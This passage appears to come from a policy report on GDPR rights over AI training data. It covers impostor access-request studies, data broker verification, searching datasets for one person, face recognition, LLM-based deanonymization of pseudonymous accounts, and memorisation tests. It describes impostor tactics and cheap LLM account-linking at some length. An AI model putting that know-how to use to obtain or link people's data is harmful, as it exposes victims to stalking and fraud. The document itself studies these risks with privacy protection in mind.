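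European law may push organisations to answer requests too readily. Pavur and Knerr (2019) argue in *GDPArrrrr* that a company with a month to reply and the risk of a large fine may find it safer to answer a doubtful request than to challenge a genuine one. The penalties that Singh and Cobbe describe partly support this argument. The maximum fine for failing to fulfil people's rights is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, which is twice the maximum for breaking the specific security obligations. The difference is smaller than it looks, because sending someone's data to an impostor can also violate the GDPR's basic principle of security, which carries the higher maximum.

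### Tests with false requests

Soon after the GDPR took effect in 2018, researchers began to test how easily an impostor could use it. In Pavur and Knerr's study, about 150 organisations received requests in Knerr's name from an email account she had never used. She had agreed to the requests but did not help with them. The requests relied at first on details a stranger could find or guess, such as her phone number, and later on what earlier replies had revealed.

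For *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*, Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019) posed as two of their co-authors and sent altered scans of an identity card when an organisation asked for one. They then told the organisations that had failed how to improve their checks. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (Di Martino, Meers and colleagues, 2022) reports that they tested most of the same organisations again two years later, this time by registered letter and on behalf of five volunteers.

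The largest sample is in *GDPR* (Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues, 2020). The researchers sent 326 requests for their own data, mostly to popular websites where they had opened accounts, and 58 of the organisations asked for no identification. They later wrote to 51 organisations that had relied on the sender's email address, this time using a new address that closely resembled the original.

| Test | Organisations tested | Sent data to the impostor |
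|---|---|---|
| Pavur and Knerr | About 150, of which slightly more than half held data on Knerr | About a quarter of those that held data |
| Di Martino and colleagues, first test | 55, including 14 that accepted requests only after a log-in | 15, none of which required a log-in |
| Di Martino and colleagues, second test | 40 of the same organisations, all with manual procedures | 17 |
| Bufalieri and colleagues | 51 that had relied on the sender's email address | 19 |

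These rates are not directly comparable, and none of the samples represents business in general. A quarter of the organisations that held data on Knerr amounts to only about 20 of the 150 she and Pavur wrote to, and Bufalieri and colleagues chose their 51 because the checks already looked weak. But the failures were not confined to obscure companies, since two of the three teams worked largely from lists of the most visited websites.

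An education company sent Knerr's full US Social Security number to Pavur and Knerr without any identity check. A security firm that Knerr had never heard of sent old usernames and passwords of hers that it had collected from leaks. The passwords still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including one at an online bank. Other replies contained records of her hotel stays and several years of her rail journeys.

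Impostors did best where an employee could make exceptions. When Pavur and Knerr told a large gaming company that they had forgotten the account password, it sent the data without further checks. A British rail operator first asked for a copy of a passport but then accepted a postmarked envelope. In the second test by Di Martino and colleagues, a company required a log-in, so the researchers tried to cancel the request. The company replied that the data was ready and offered to send it anyway. At least ten of the organisations that failed the test by Bufalieri and colleagues had noticed that the email address was wrong. They first answered that they had no data for that address, but sent the victim's data to it after the researchers explained whose account they meant.

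Scanned identity documents were also poor protection. Bufalieri and colleagues sent 25 organisations a scan of a genuine document with everything blacked out except the name and date of birth, at a resolution too low to show security features. Twenty-one accepted it, and the other four refused a redacted document but accepted a blurred one. The researchers were requesting their own data, so nobody was impersonated, but the organisations could not have distinguished the scans from forgeries. Privacy-conscious people should black out unnecessary details, but doing so also makes a document easier to forge.

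Telling organisations about the problem did not reliably solve it. Of the 15 that failed the first test by Di Martino and colleagues, eight failed again two years later, and nine others failed for the first time. The comparison is not exact because the second test used posted letters, which some organisations may have been less prepared for, and the letters gave an excuse for the unfamiliar email address. However, the researchers had advised organisations to confirm every request through the email address already on file, which would have been enough to pass both tests.

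A false request can also destroy data. About 3% of organisations misread Pavur and Knerr's letter as a deletion request and removed Knerr's account without checking who had sent it. In a test by Bufalieri and colleagues, one website deleted an account and notified the impostor but not the owner.

An attacker can use data from one company to get past another's checks. For example, a date of birth can help answer a security question. *From Shield to Sword*, a study with fieldwork between November 2020 and February 2021, describes how six people sent 718 false requests in the names of three consenting strangers. They began with little more than each victim's name and workplace, forged no documents and made no phone calls in the victims' names. They still obtained a national identity card, bank details and loan information. They got similar amounts of data on all three victims, although one was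 highly privacy-aware and another was a semi-public figure, which suggests that personal caution offers limited protection when organisations' procedures are weak.

All these tests predate the AI tools that can now produce a convincing document or imitate a voice. Better forgeries may change little for organisations that accept a blurred or blacked-out scan, because such a scan already proved almost nothing. They will probably matter more for companies that do examine documents, or that trust an employee to recognise a voice. A phone call can still be useful if the company dials a number it already has, because the call then checks whether the person making the request has that phone. Di Martino and colleagues recommend that the company place the call, since a caller can fake the number that appears on the screen. But they also learned of an impostor who was divorcing the person whose data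 he or she wanted, and an impostor in the same household may be able to answer the phone.

Lauradoux considers an even stronger attacker, a government that can issue a real passport in a dissident's name. He did not try the attack, for ethical reasons. He argues that a document is secure against such an attacker only if the organisation already knows the person's face or another physical trait, meets the requester in person and has staff trained to examine documents. Online services rarely meet all these conditions. He suggests instead confirming the request through a second channel that the organisation knew about beforehand. A phone number that first appears in the request would not help, because the impostor could have supplied it.

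### What data brokers ask for

Most people who send requests are who they claim to be, and for them the greater risk is that a company asks for too much information. Data brokers are a useful test case because they usually have no log-in to check identity with. In their first study, van Kempen and colleagues gave all 454 brokers whatever details about the researcher the brokers demanded.

Nearly all the brokers wanted a name and an email address, 192 wanted a full or partial home address, and 103 wanted a phone number. Some asked for more unusual details, such as marital status, recently visited locations or a supermarket loyalty number. Forty-five demanded information that the researchers class as sensitive, such as all or part of a Social Security number, a copy of an identity document, a selfie, a signature or a signed affidavit. California requires a signed declaration before a business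 discloses specific pieces of data, so some of the 45 may have been following the rules.

Of the brokers contacted, 195 never answered, most of the rest said they held nothing, and only 22 supplied any data. Some of the 22 sent only categories of data, and five apparently returned little more than what the researcher had put in the request. Outsiders don't know what the silent brokers held, but at least one of them had the researcher's current address, because its identity quiz listed the address as one of the choices. The broker displayed the address before it had verified who was taking the quiz.

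Giving brokers more sensitive information did not guarantee an answer either. Six brokers received the researcher's full Social Security number, and four of them never replied. Two others asked for the last four digits of that number or a redacted identity document, then said they could not verify the researcher. Four brokers added the researcher's email address to their marketing lists, although the law forbids them to use information from a request this way.

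The two brokers that supplied the most confidential data, one a credit report and the other insurance records, handled delivery better. Both asked for more proof than average, then mailed the data, or a link to it, to the researcher's home address. This gives some protection even if an impostor passes the check, provided the address is up to date and the impostor does not live there.

The second study, *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), covers deletion and opt-out requests. Brokers reported receiving about 99 million opt-out requests and 58 million deletion requests in 2024, but only 4 million access requests. In late 2025 the researchers sent brokers on California's register 322 deletion requests in the name of an invented man and 358 opt-out requests in the name of an invented woman.

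Despite the ban on verifying opt-outs, 22% of brokers verified the woman's identity. Another 39% did not say they were verifying her but asked for more information than they seemed to need to find her data. The 39% figure is less certain because an outsider cannot easily judge how much information is too much. A broker with thousands of people called Maria Garcia, for example, may need a date of birth or an address to find the right one.

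Over-asking could be more widespread than the study found, because the researchers left out 82 brokers whose opt-out procedures required information the team could not or would not invent, including Social Security numbers and cookie values. Some of those demands may have been lawful, since a company that tracks only browsers may need a cookie to find any records. It is harder to justify demanding a Social Security number for that reason.

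Only 97 of the 322 brokers reported the outcome of a deletion request. The researchers count the other 70% as non-compliant, although some brokers may have considered the confirmation page on their website a response. A few said they had deleted data about an invented man. One attached a sample of its records, which contained information about real people. The two invented people also began receiving marketing emails, from three brokers in total.

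Using invented people avoided sending real people's details to hundreds of companies and kept the brokers from recognising the researchers. But no broker had any data on the two invented people, so the researchers could not tell whether a genuine deletion or opt-out would have worked. A broker may also have ignored the requests because it suspected they were fake. Because neither person was real, the study also cannot measure how often brokers wrongly reject genuine people. The figures on excessive questions are less affected, because a web form has the same fields whoever fills it in.

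Two computer science students spent about 45 hours in total submitting the requests. California's central deletion platform should spare Californians much of this work, but people in other states still have to contact each broker separately or pay a service to do it.

### Fines for asking too much

California has begun to fine companies for over-verifying identity. In March 2025 its privacy regulator announced a $632,500 fine against Honda's American arm. Honda had used the same form for opt-outs as for requests that require verification, so people who only wanted to stop the sale or sharing of their data had to provide their name, postal address, email address and phone number. The fine also covered other failings, including obstacles for people who used an authorised agent. In early 2026 the regulator fined Ford $375,703, a penalty that van Kempen and colleagues attribute to excessive identity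 verification in its opt-out process.

These cases concern the ban on verifying opt-outs, which is the clearest rule in this area. A regulator can more easily prove that a form has an unlawful field than that a company was too suspicious of one person's access request. The fines are small for carmakers, though they might be serious for some of the brokers that used similar forms. The cases give companies a reason to separate opt-outs from other requests, so that people don't have to supply more data to limit how their data is used.

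### Checking a person who appears in training data

An AI developer can verify its own customers in much the same way as any other online service. If Orla wants her chatbot conversations, the developer can ask her to log in and, where the data is sensitive, to enter a code as well. Lauradoux describes Google's data-export tool, Google Takeout, as a good example. Whoever logs in receives only that account's data. Someone who has stolen her password could request the data, but could usually read the conversations in her account without doing so.

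Checking Orla's identity is harder for the newspaper page about her crash, because she has never dealt with the developer and so has no password or phone number on file with it. California's method of matching data points works badly here. The developer knows her name, age, street and town, the date of the crash and her injury from the page, but anyone who read the same newspaper could supply these details. Matching three of them would not show that Orla sent the letter. The developer could use only private facts instead, but it might not have any.

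A passport would be more relevant to this page than to posts under a username, because it would show that the requester is called Orla Brandt and is about the right age. But the tests show that a scan proves little, and the developer would acquire a document more sensitive than the newspaper page. The developer could reduce the harm by viewing the passport briefly and not keeping a copy, though an expert forgery would still pass.

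How much proof the developer asks for should depend on what the requester wants done. If someone falsely asks it to leave the newspaper page out of future training, Orla loses very little, so a light check is enough. A request for copies of the pages that mention her needs a stricter check. Each page may be public, but a file of all four hundred could show a former husband where she has moved and whom she sees. Erasure and correction can also be abused. Lauradoux warns that a government could pose as a dissident to delete the dissident's blog or alter what the dissident had published. A personal enemy could try the same with a developer's records.

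When someone requests a correction, the developer can often check the claim instead of relying on the requester's identity. A police report that names the driver is good evidence that Orla was the passenger, whether she or her brother sends it, while even a genuine passport is no evidence of who was driving. The developer can correct the error based on the report without sending anyone her file, so if an impostor supplied the report, the only result would be an accurate record.

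## Finding one person's records in a training dataset

Once the developer accepts that Orla Brandt wrote the letter, it has to work out which of its billions of pages are about her. Its search can return pages about other people, which lowers precision, the share of returned pages that are about her. It can also miss pages about her, which lowers recall, the share of all the pages about her that the search finds. If the dataset contains 60 pages about her and a search returns 20 pages, 15 of them about her, the search has 75% precision and 25% recall.

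### How a search works

Orla first gives the developer details to search for, such as her name, a previous surname, a username or a web page address. The developer looks these up in an index, because scanning the whole dataset for each request would be far too slow.

One common kind of index, the suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "Orla Brandt" begins are therefore next to each other. To find them, the software compares the name with the entry in the middle of the list, discards the half where the name can't be, and repeats. Even with a trillion positions, this takes only about 40 steps.

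This kind of search finds only the exact characters searched for. "Orla Brandt" does not match "Brandt, Orla", "O. Brandt", a nickname or the misspelling "Orla Brant". The developer can search for such variants, but a short one like "O. Brandt" also matches more people other than her. No list of variants will find a page that describes her without naming her. For example, the newspaper's second report on the crash might call her only "a 52-year-old Carrick woman", even though many people in the town know who she is.

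Somebody then has to separate Orla from her namesakes by comparing other facts on each page, such as a town, an employer or an age. A page that mentions Carrick is more likely to be about her, but filtering by such facts can miss pages about her that don't include them.

### What each extra fact costs

The numbers in this example are invented. Daniel Walsh's name is much more common than Orla's. In the developer's dataset, 10,000 pages contain his name, which 200 people share, and 50 of those pages are about him. Of those 50, 30 mention his town, 20 mention his employer and 12 mention both. Of the 9,950 pages about other men called Daniel Walsh, 100 mention the same town, 40 mention the same employer and 3 mention both.

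| Search | Pages found | About him | Precision | His pages missed | What he has to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0 | His name |
| Name and town | 130 | 30 | 23% | 20 | Also where he lives |
| Name, town and employer | 15 | 12 | 80% | 38 | Also where he works |
| Name, and either town or employer | 175 | 38 | 22% | 12 | Also where he lives and works |

When the search uses only his name, 199 of every 200 pages it finds are about somebody else. Adding the town makes the results 46 times more precise but loses 20 of his pages, and adding the employer loses another 18. The search that requires both facts is the most precise, but it misses three-quarters of what the developer has about him. The last search requires him to disclose the same information and finds three times as many of his pages, but an employee then has to read 175 pages to weed out the wrong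 ones. That takes a morning, which is reasonable for answering one letter in a way that reading 10,000 pages is not.

Daniel gives up these facts before anyone knows whether the developer has any pages about him. It would be better if the developer first counted the hits for the name and asked for a second fact only if there were too many to read. Orla's name is rare enough that she might then never have to say where she works.

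Some requests need a more precise search than others. If Daniel wants copies of his data, the results of the 80% search would include three pages about other men, so someone should check every page before the developer sends them. If he objects to the use of his data in future training, the developer could leave out all 130 pages that match his name and town. This would also exclude pages about his namesakes, but they would probably not mind, and most would never notice. A correction needs the most care, because applying it to another man's page would create an error about someone who never contacted the developer.

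### Asking for web addresses

Searching by web address avoids most of this arithmetic, because Orla has read the page and knows it is about her. The CNIL gives the example of a developer that has scraped so much text that keyword searches are very difficult. The developer could keep an index of every address it scraped and ask requesters for the addresses of the pages concerned. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives much of the web, already publishes such an index for its collection.

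An address index is also safer to keep than a full-text index. Someone who steals it can check whether the developer has a particular page, but a search for a person's name would find only pages with that name in the address.

But Orla has to find the pages first. A search engine will show her many that are still online, but not a page that its owner deleted after the developer copied it. The same text or picture may also be at an address she doesn't know. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced a military document showing a US Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name. The copy in the dataset they examined came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. Once Orla has pointed to one page, the developer can find some of these copies itself by taking a distinctive sentence from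 that page and searching for it elsewhere.

The CNIL's July 2024 draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), stated that developers who scrape the web "must retain" the domain names and full page addresses, so that they could give them to people who asked where their data came from. The current text drops this requirement. It presents keeping and indexing addresses as one way to check whether someone's data is in the dataset, and developers need only give requesters the source information they have. *Informing data subjects* (2026) calls publishing addresses and collection dates good practice, but not an obligation.

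The change makes compliance easier for developers but makes Orla's records harder to find, because an address is often the best clue she can offer. Keeping the address of a public newspaper page also creates little extra risk, and the 2024 draft encouraged developers to keep source details of that kind. If the page is still online, a developer that has discarded its addresses can open the page and search its dataset for a sentence from it.

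### Searching the text itself

Research on open datasets casts doubt on the assumption in the CNIL's example that keyword search is very difficult at this scale. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes suffix-array indexes that together cover 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). On one of the collections, counting how often a phrase occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The software can also retrieve documents that contain a combination of phrases, such as Daniel's name with either his town or his employer. The index is large, though, because it needs seven bytes for every token, including two for the text itself.

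A compressed version removes much of that drawback. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rearranged the text so that similar characters fall together, which makes it easier to compress, and kept enough information to search it and restore the original. Their index of 46 terabytes of web text is 44% as large as the text itself. Building it would take 50 days on one large server, or 19 hours on 75 of them. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 terabytes, would take 1,200 days on one server. Retrieving a 3,000-character passage takes up to 4.5 seconds, so a developer could fetch 10,000 of them one after another in about half a day.

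These are modest costs for a company that trains large models. Some developers may find their data harder to search, because they may have dozens of datasets in different formats and may have deleted some after training. But a developer that still has its text can no longer cite volume alone as the reason it cannot search for a name.

Xu and colleagues also let the public search their indexes through a website. Orla could search for her own name, read the pages that contain it and refer the developer to them. The indexes cover two well-known training collections and three Common Crawl archives from early 2025, so a match would not prove that her developer used the page, but it would be a good reason to ask. Her former husband could run the same search. If a developer has trained on public archives, refusing to build an index protects her only a little, because others have already built one.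 An index of a private dataset is more dangerous because it may reveal pages that are no longer available anywhere else, so the developer would need to restrict and log access to it.

Another tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), compares answers from OLMo, an open model made by the Allen Institute for AI, with all 3.2 billion documents in the model's training data. Within about 4.5 seconds, the user sees which phrases in the answer occur word for word in the data and can open the documents that contain them. Most of the web documents include a link to the original page. If OLMo described Orla as the driver, she could use the tool to look for the page the mistake came from.

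She might also be misled, because a phrase such as "was driving when her car left the road" could match reports about dozens of other accidents. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool displays at most ten documents for each phrase, chosen at random if there are more, so its results are not a complete answer to an access request. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool could make personal information in the training data easier to find.

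Exact matching works less well when someone has changed the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that also appear in many unrelated files. A rewritten version of Orla's newspaper story would cause a similar problem. Methods that compare how many small fragments two texts share work better on changed text, but they also return more close but wrong matches for somebody to check.

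Searching by account is much simpler. BigCode, an open research project, has a web page where programmers can enter their username on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and see whether The Stack, BigCode's dataset of source code, includes their projects. Because GitHub lists code under its owner's username, the search doesn't mix up people who share a name. But it finds only code that the person owns, so if another programmer had left Orla's email address in their own project, searching for her username would not find it.

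### What audits have found

Hong and colleagues audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries (0.1%) from DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The images and captions came from web pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. The dataset's creators had tried to protect people by blurring faces.

The sample included credit cards, driving licences, passports and Social Security numbers. Some captions gave a person's full name together with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Hong and colleagues estimate that the full dataset contains 136,000 to 200,000 images of CVs or cover letters from people they could also find elsewhere online, and 100 million to 119 million images with real faces that the blurring software missed. Most of those faces are very small, which makes the figure less alarming than it sounds, but many are clear.

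The search for CVs shows how much manual work it can take to match records to people. A search for words such as "resume" found 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers discarded everything that was illegible, obviously fake or not a CV, which left 805. They then looked for each person on LinkedIn or in the news, and accepted a match only if the name and at least three other details agreed, such as a middle name, job title, city, university or graduation year. Only 168 documents passed. Many of the other 637 probably belonged to real people with no public profile, so a strict rule like this reduces wrong matches but also misses many correct ones.

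Automatic tools for detecting personal data were even less reliable on their own. One tool flagged 1.3 million captions in the sample as containing a name, but many of these flags were wrong. It also wrongly flagged random strings of digits as identity or bank account numbers. A developer that used it alone to remove personal data would delete harmless material and still leave some names behind. The tool would be more useful for making a shortlist for people to check.

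People have had mixed results searching image datasets themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, offers a tool from the company Spawning for finding and removing one's own images. LAION-5B's creators recommended a website for searching that earlier dataset of 5 billion images by text. The website has since closed, though anyone with the data can still run the software. Hong and colleagues point out that snoopers could use the same search, and that people must suspect they are in a dataset before they think to look.

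Finding an image also does not guarantee its removal. When someone discovered their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. LAION-5B and CommonPool both consist of links and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Deleting a link does not remove the copies users have already made, and users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times by the time of the audit.

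### Why faces are harder

If a photo of Orla has her name in its caption, the developer can find it the same way it finds a newspaper page. If she has a copy of the photo, the developer can calculate its fingerprint and look for images with the same or nearly the same fingerprint. Neither method finds a picture that a stranger took of her at a concert and posted without her name.

To find that picture, the developer has to recognise Orla's face. She sends a clear photo, and software converts her face into a template, a list of numbers designed to be similar for pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. The software then compares her template with one for every face in the dataset. Orla can consent to this use of her own face, but nobody has asked the millions of others. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception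 applies, such as their explicit consent. Deleting each template immediately after comparing it would be safer than storing them all, but the developer would still have to scan everybody's face to answer one person's request.

So a developer that wanted to find every requester's face would have to build something very close to the product of Clearview AI, an American company. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, describes how Clearview scrapes pictures of faces from the public web, converts them into templates and stores them in a database that its clients can search. If Orla sent Clearview a photo, it could search for her just as it does for a client. Clearview would have trouble claiming that it cannot find her, whereas the developer of an image generator could plausibly make that claim.

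European authorities have tried to stop Clearview for years, with limited success. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it considered Clearview's activities outside British data protection law. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that working for foreign police and government agencies does not put the company outside that law. It sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

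Clearview then obtained permission to appeal again. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). More than four years after the fine, the parties were still arguing in court about whether the law applies to Clearview. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* mentions other European penalties, including one from Italy's regulator under the GDPR.

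An order to delete only the faces of UK residents would be hard for Clearview to carry out, because a face rarely shows where a person lives. The company would have to find out more about the people in its database or delete far more faces than the order required.

### Linking accounts with language models

A name search also misses posts written under a username. Someone with enough time can sometimes work out who wrote them from details mentioned in passing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can now do this cheaply for thousands of accounts.

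The researchers needed test cases with known answers that wouldn't expose anyone trying to stay anonymous. For some tests, they took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. For others, they split the posts of a single user of the discussion site Reddit into two artificial accounts. The models then had to match the two accounts, or decline to guess if confidence was low.

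| Test | Where the match could be | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name 338 Hacker News users | Anywhere on the web | 67% | 90% |
| Find the Hacker News accounts of 987 people on LinkedIn | About 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Connect Reddit users' posts in different film forums | 9,781 accounts | 3% | 99% |
| Connect Reddit users' earlier and later posts | 10,000 accounts | About a third | 99% |

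An older statistical method found only 0.1% of the right accounts in the LinkedIn test at the same precision. Naming someone by searching the web cost between $1 and $4. The result depended heavily on how much people wrote. In the film test, at 90% precision, recall was 3% for users who mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% for those who mentioned ten or more.

Another test used real pseudonymous data from interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The models appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists correctly and two wrongly. This result is less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

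These recall figures are probably too high for the average user. People who link their forum account to their CV are not trying very hard to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts deliberately kept separate. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for other people. Some of the forum posts may also have been in the models' training data. More reasoning improved the results, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain them.

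For a developer answering requests, there is another complication. Most of the tests assumed that everybody had a match somewhere among the candidates, while many people who write to a developer will have no pseudonymous posts in its dataset. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision in that situation, which in simpler notation is

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of requesters who have a match, T the share of those people whose match the method finds, M the share of them for whom it picks the wrong account, and F the share of people without any match for whom it picks an account anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 45% and that M and F are both 0.5%. If every requester has a match, precision is 99%. If one in ten has a match, precision falls to 90%, and if only one in a hundred has, it falls to 47%, so that more than half of the answers would be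 wrong. A developer can make the method more cautious, at the price of finding fewer people. Lermen and colleagues calculate that it could still find about 9% of the real matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had one.

### Whether a developer that can link must link

Now that linking usernames to real people is cheap, developers will find it harder to claim that they cannot identify anyone. The claim was already weak for pages that name Orla, since an ordinary index would find them. Hong and colleagues doubt that regulators would accept "we have your data but can't delete it because we can't find it". Developers could once point to the time and money it would take to identify the person behind a username. That argument no longer works for people who have written a lot about themselves, because identifying them costs only a few dollars each, so their posts are more likely to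 count as personal data.

This does not mean the developer must link every username to a name. A profile of a forum user's town, job and age, inferred from her posts, looks like the "additional information" that Article 11 does not require a controller to process, even if the developer already has all the posts. But someone could argue that a company with a powerful language model is always in a position to identify people. The wording allows both readings, but the first has much better consequences.

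If the developer had to search for pseudonymous accounts whenever it received a name, answering Orla's letter would mean profiling the people who wrote millions of posts, including people who use a pseudonym because they are afraid of someone. If the letter really came from her former husband and he passed the identity check, the developer would hand him the posts she wrote about him on a support forum. Even at 99% precision, one match in a hundred would expose a stranger's account.

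The drawback of rejecting such a duty is that a developer relying only on the clues Orla sends will miss some records about her. She may have forgotten a username from 20 years ago, and she cannot list posts in which other people describe her without her name. But the developer can reduce the harm without learning who anyone is, for example by leaving out an entire support forum or by removing identifying details from every post, whether or not anyone has complained.

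The better rule is to let the requester decide which links the developer makes. If Orla sends her name or a username, the developer should search for it. If the developer has reason to doubt that an account is hers, it should ask for evidence. When it searches for her name, it could use a language model to tell her apart from other people with the same name on the pages it finds. This would save an employee from reading them all and would not identify anyone who had chosen to write under another name. The exception is a developer that already links accounts to people for its own purposes, such as advertising. Like Apple with Siri, it should have to use those links to answer Orla's request too.

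## Finding and changing what a trained model holds about a person

Correcting Orla Brandt's newspaper page in the dataset does not change the chatbot's answer. Whether she can also demand a change to the model depends on whether the model contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about this.

### Whether a model contains personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the clearest argument that a language model doesn't store personal data. Language models process text as tokens, so in the paper's example the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores how strongly such fragments tend to follow one another in different contexts, which the authority regarded as information about language and not about Mia Müller. Unlike "ller", the IP addresses and vehicle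 identification numbers that the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal data point to a particular device or car, and so to a person.

The authority also argued that a model is unlike an encrypted file, because no key turns its parameters back into the training texts. It knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but thought their attacks might take too much skill and time, or be too legally doubtful, to count as a realistic way of identifying anyone.

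The chatbot answered an ordinary question with a sentence that is enough to harm Orla, even if nobody can ever recover the rest of the dataset. The point about encryption is correct, but it does little to address that harm.

Five months later, the EU's data protection authorities said in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that whether a model holds personal data depends on the model. They think a model's parameters can absorb personal data in mathematical form, and that the data still relates to a person even if extracting it takes software. Inaccurate details count too, so a false statement about Orla, derived statistically, can be her personal data. A model designed to supply information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

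For other models, the developer has to show that nobody is likely to extract personal data from the parameters or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by asking the model questions. The likelihood must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, so a low average leak rate is not a defence if Orla's page leaks. The EDPB expects regulators to consider different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. It also warns that a successful test proves resistance only to the attacks the developer tried.

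Under Hamburg's view, Orla could make requests about the training dataset and the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not about the model. A company that downloaded the model would not, under this view, process personal data just by storing its copy. Under the EDPB's view, her rights extend to the model unless the developer can back up its claim that the model is anonymous. She can object to a false answer under both views, but they differ on whether the developer can just block the answer or must also consider changing the model.

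Hamburg has since given up its position. CR-online (2025), a German legal blog, reports that the city's commissioner abandoned it on 22 May 2025, at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's plan to train AI on its users' data. Pesch (2025) also describes the reversal, citing two independent sources. The Hamburg authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, confirms that the EDPB's opinion replaces the Hamburg theses. Germany's federal commissioner likewise accepts, in a press release (BfDI 2025), that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Hamburg's approach to supervision has changed less than its legal position, and still concentrates on safeguards in the system around the model.

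### Testing a model for one person

To test whether a model holds data about Orla, the developer needs to know what to ask it. The CNIL suggests first finding the person in the training data, if the developer still has it, and then checking whether the model can repeat that data. If the training data is gone, the developer can work from the kinds of sources it used. The CNIL also accepts that a developer may ask requesters for the prompts they think reveal their data. Orla already has such a prompt, but someone who only suspects that a model holds data about her would have to guess.

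The developer can ask the model a direct question or give it the beginning of a known text to continue. Suppose the developer enters "Orla Brandt, 52, of Mill Lane, Carrick, was driving when her car left the road on". If the model continues with "3 March 2019", it has almost certainly memorised the news report, because it would be very unlikely to guess the date. If the developer enters only "In the Carrick crash, Orla Brandt was" and the model continues with "driving", it may be guessing, since newspapers usually mention the driver.

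Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the developer should repeat each prompt. The developer should also run it with invented names for comparison. If the model makes Orla the driver in 15 of 20 answers, and makes the invented Nora Brandel the driver in 14 of 20 when her name is used instead, it is probably guessing. If it makes Nora the driver in only two, it has learned something that connects Orla with driving.

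Searching a model's answers for exact phrases will miss some memorised text. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reviews research in which models, especially larger ones, reproduced the meaning of training passages in different words. Translating a prompt or slightly changing its style can also change the output. Models memorise more when they train on the same text repeatedly. Removing duplicates from the dataset reduces memorisation considerably, so a developer can protect many people without knowing who they are.

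Staufer proposes a more systematic test. It treats a fact as a person, a property and a value, such as "Orla Brandt", "place of birth" and "Galway". The developer puts the true value and many false ones into the same sentence and measures how surprising the model finds each version. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −Σ log p(w_t | w_<t)

Here p(w_t | w_<t) is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A lower NLL means the sentence is more probable under the model.

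Comparing these numbers directly would be misleading, because "Orla" is an Irish name and a model would find "Orla Brandt was born in Dublin" plausible without knowing anything about her. Staufer corrects for this with the score

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

where h is Orla, v the place, h₀ a generic subject such as "This person", h′ each of several people with similar names, and α the weight of the correction. The first bracket is how much Orla's name helps the model expect that place, and the second is how much similar names help.

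In an invented example with α set to 1, Orla's name improves the result by 5.0 for Dublin and 4.5 for Galway, while similar names improve it by 4.9 and 3.0. Subtracting the similar names' improvements gives scores of 0.1 for Dublin and 1.5 for Galway, so the model appears to associate Orla herself with Galway, although Dublin would have ranked first without the subtraction. Staufer counts an association as learned if the true value ranks first, but this can also happen by luck. With 100 equally plausible false values, the true one would come first about once in 101 tries, so a test of all 243 properties in Staufer's dataset would produce two or three accidental hits.

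The test requires the developer to know the true answer, so Orla has to tell the developer where she was born before it can check whether the model holds her birthplace. The 243 properties include blood type and criminal convictions, and Staufer also adds up to four true facts to some prompts to distinguish people with the same name. A complete test could therefore leave the developer with much more information about Orla than it had before. The developer should begin with the statement she complained about and let her decide whether to test for more.

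### Memory, guesses and web search

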